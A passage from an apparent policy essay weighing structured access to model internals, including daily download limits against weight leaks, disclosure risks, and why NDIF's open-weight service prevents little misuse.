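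Such a limit would have to be strict. At two bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model takes up 2 TB, which someone could download in about nine hours at 60 MB/s. With a limit of 1 GB a day per user, one person would need five and a half years. Bau argues that most legitimate work needs only small downloads, which is true of an experiment that returns a logit difference. But a 70-billion-parameter model can produce 131 GB of activations from 1,000 short prompts, and downloading them under the same limit would take more than four months. Researchers with large jobs would have to run more of their analysis on the host's machines, and the host would have to pay for the extra capacity.

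Structured access also can't control what researchers learn. A user could discover how a closed model's safeguard works and publish the finding without downloading any weights, so the host would still need rules about disclosure. The developer bears both that risk and the risk of a leak, which is probably why companies have preferred to admit a few selected assessors.

NDIF serves open-weight models, so anyone who wants to misuse one can download it instead. The service gives more people access to hardware but prevents very little harm. Structured access makes most sense as a safeguard for models whose weights are still private, where it could let many more researchers study the internals without irreversibly releasing the weights.
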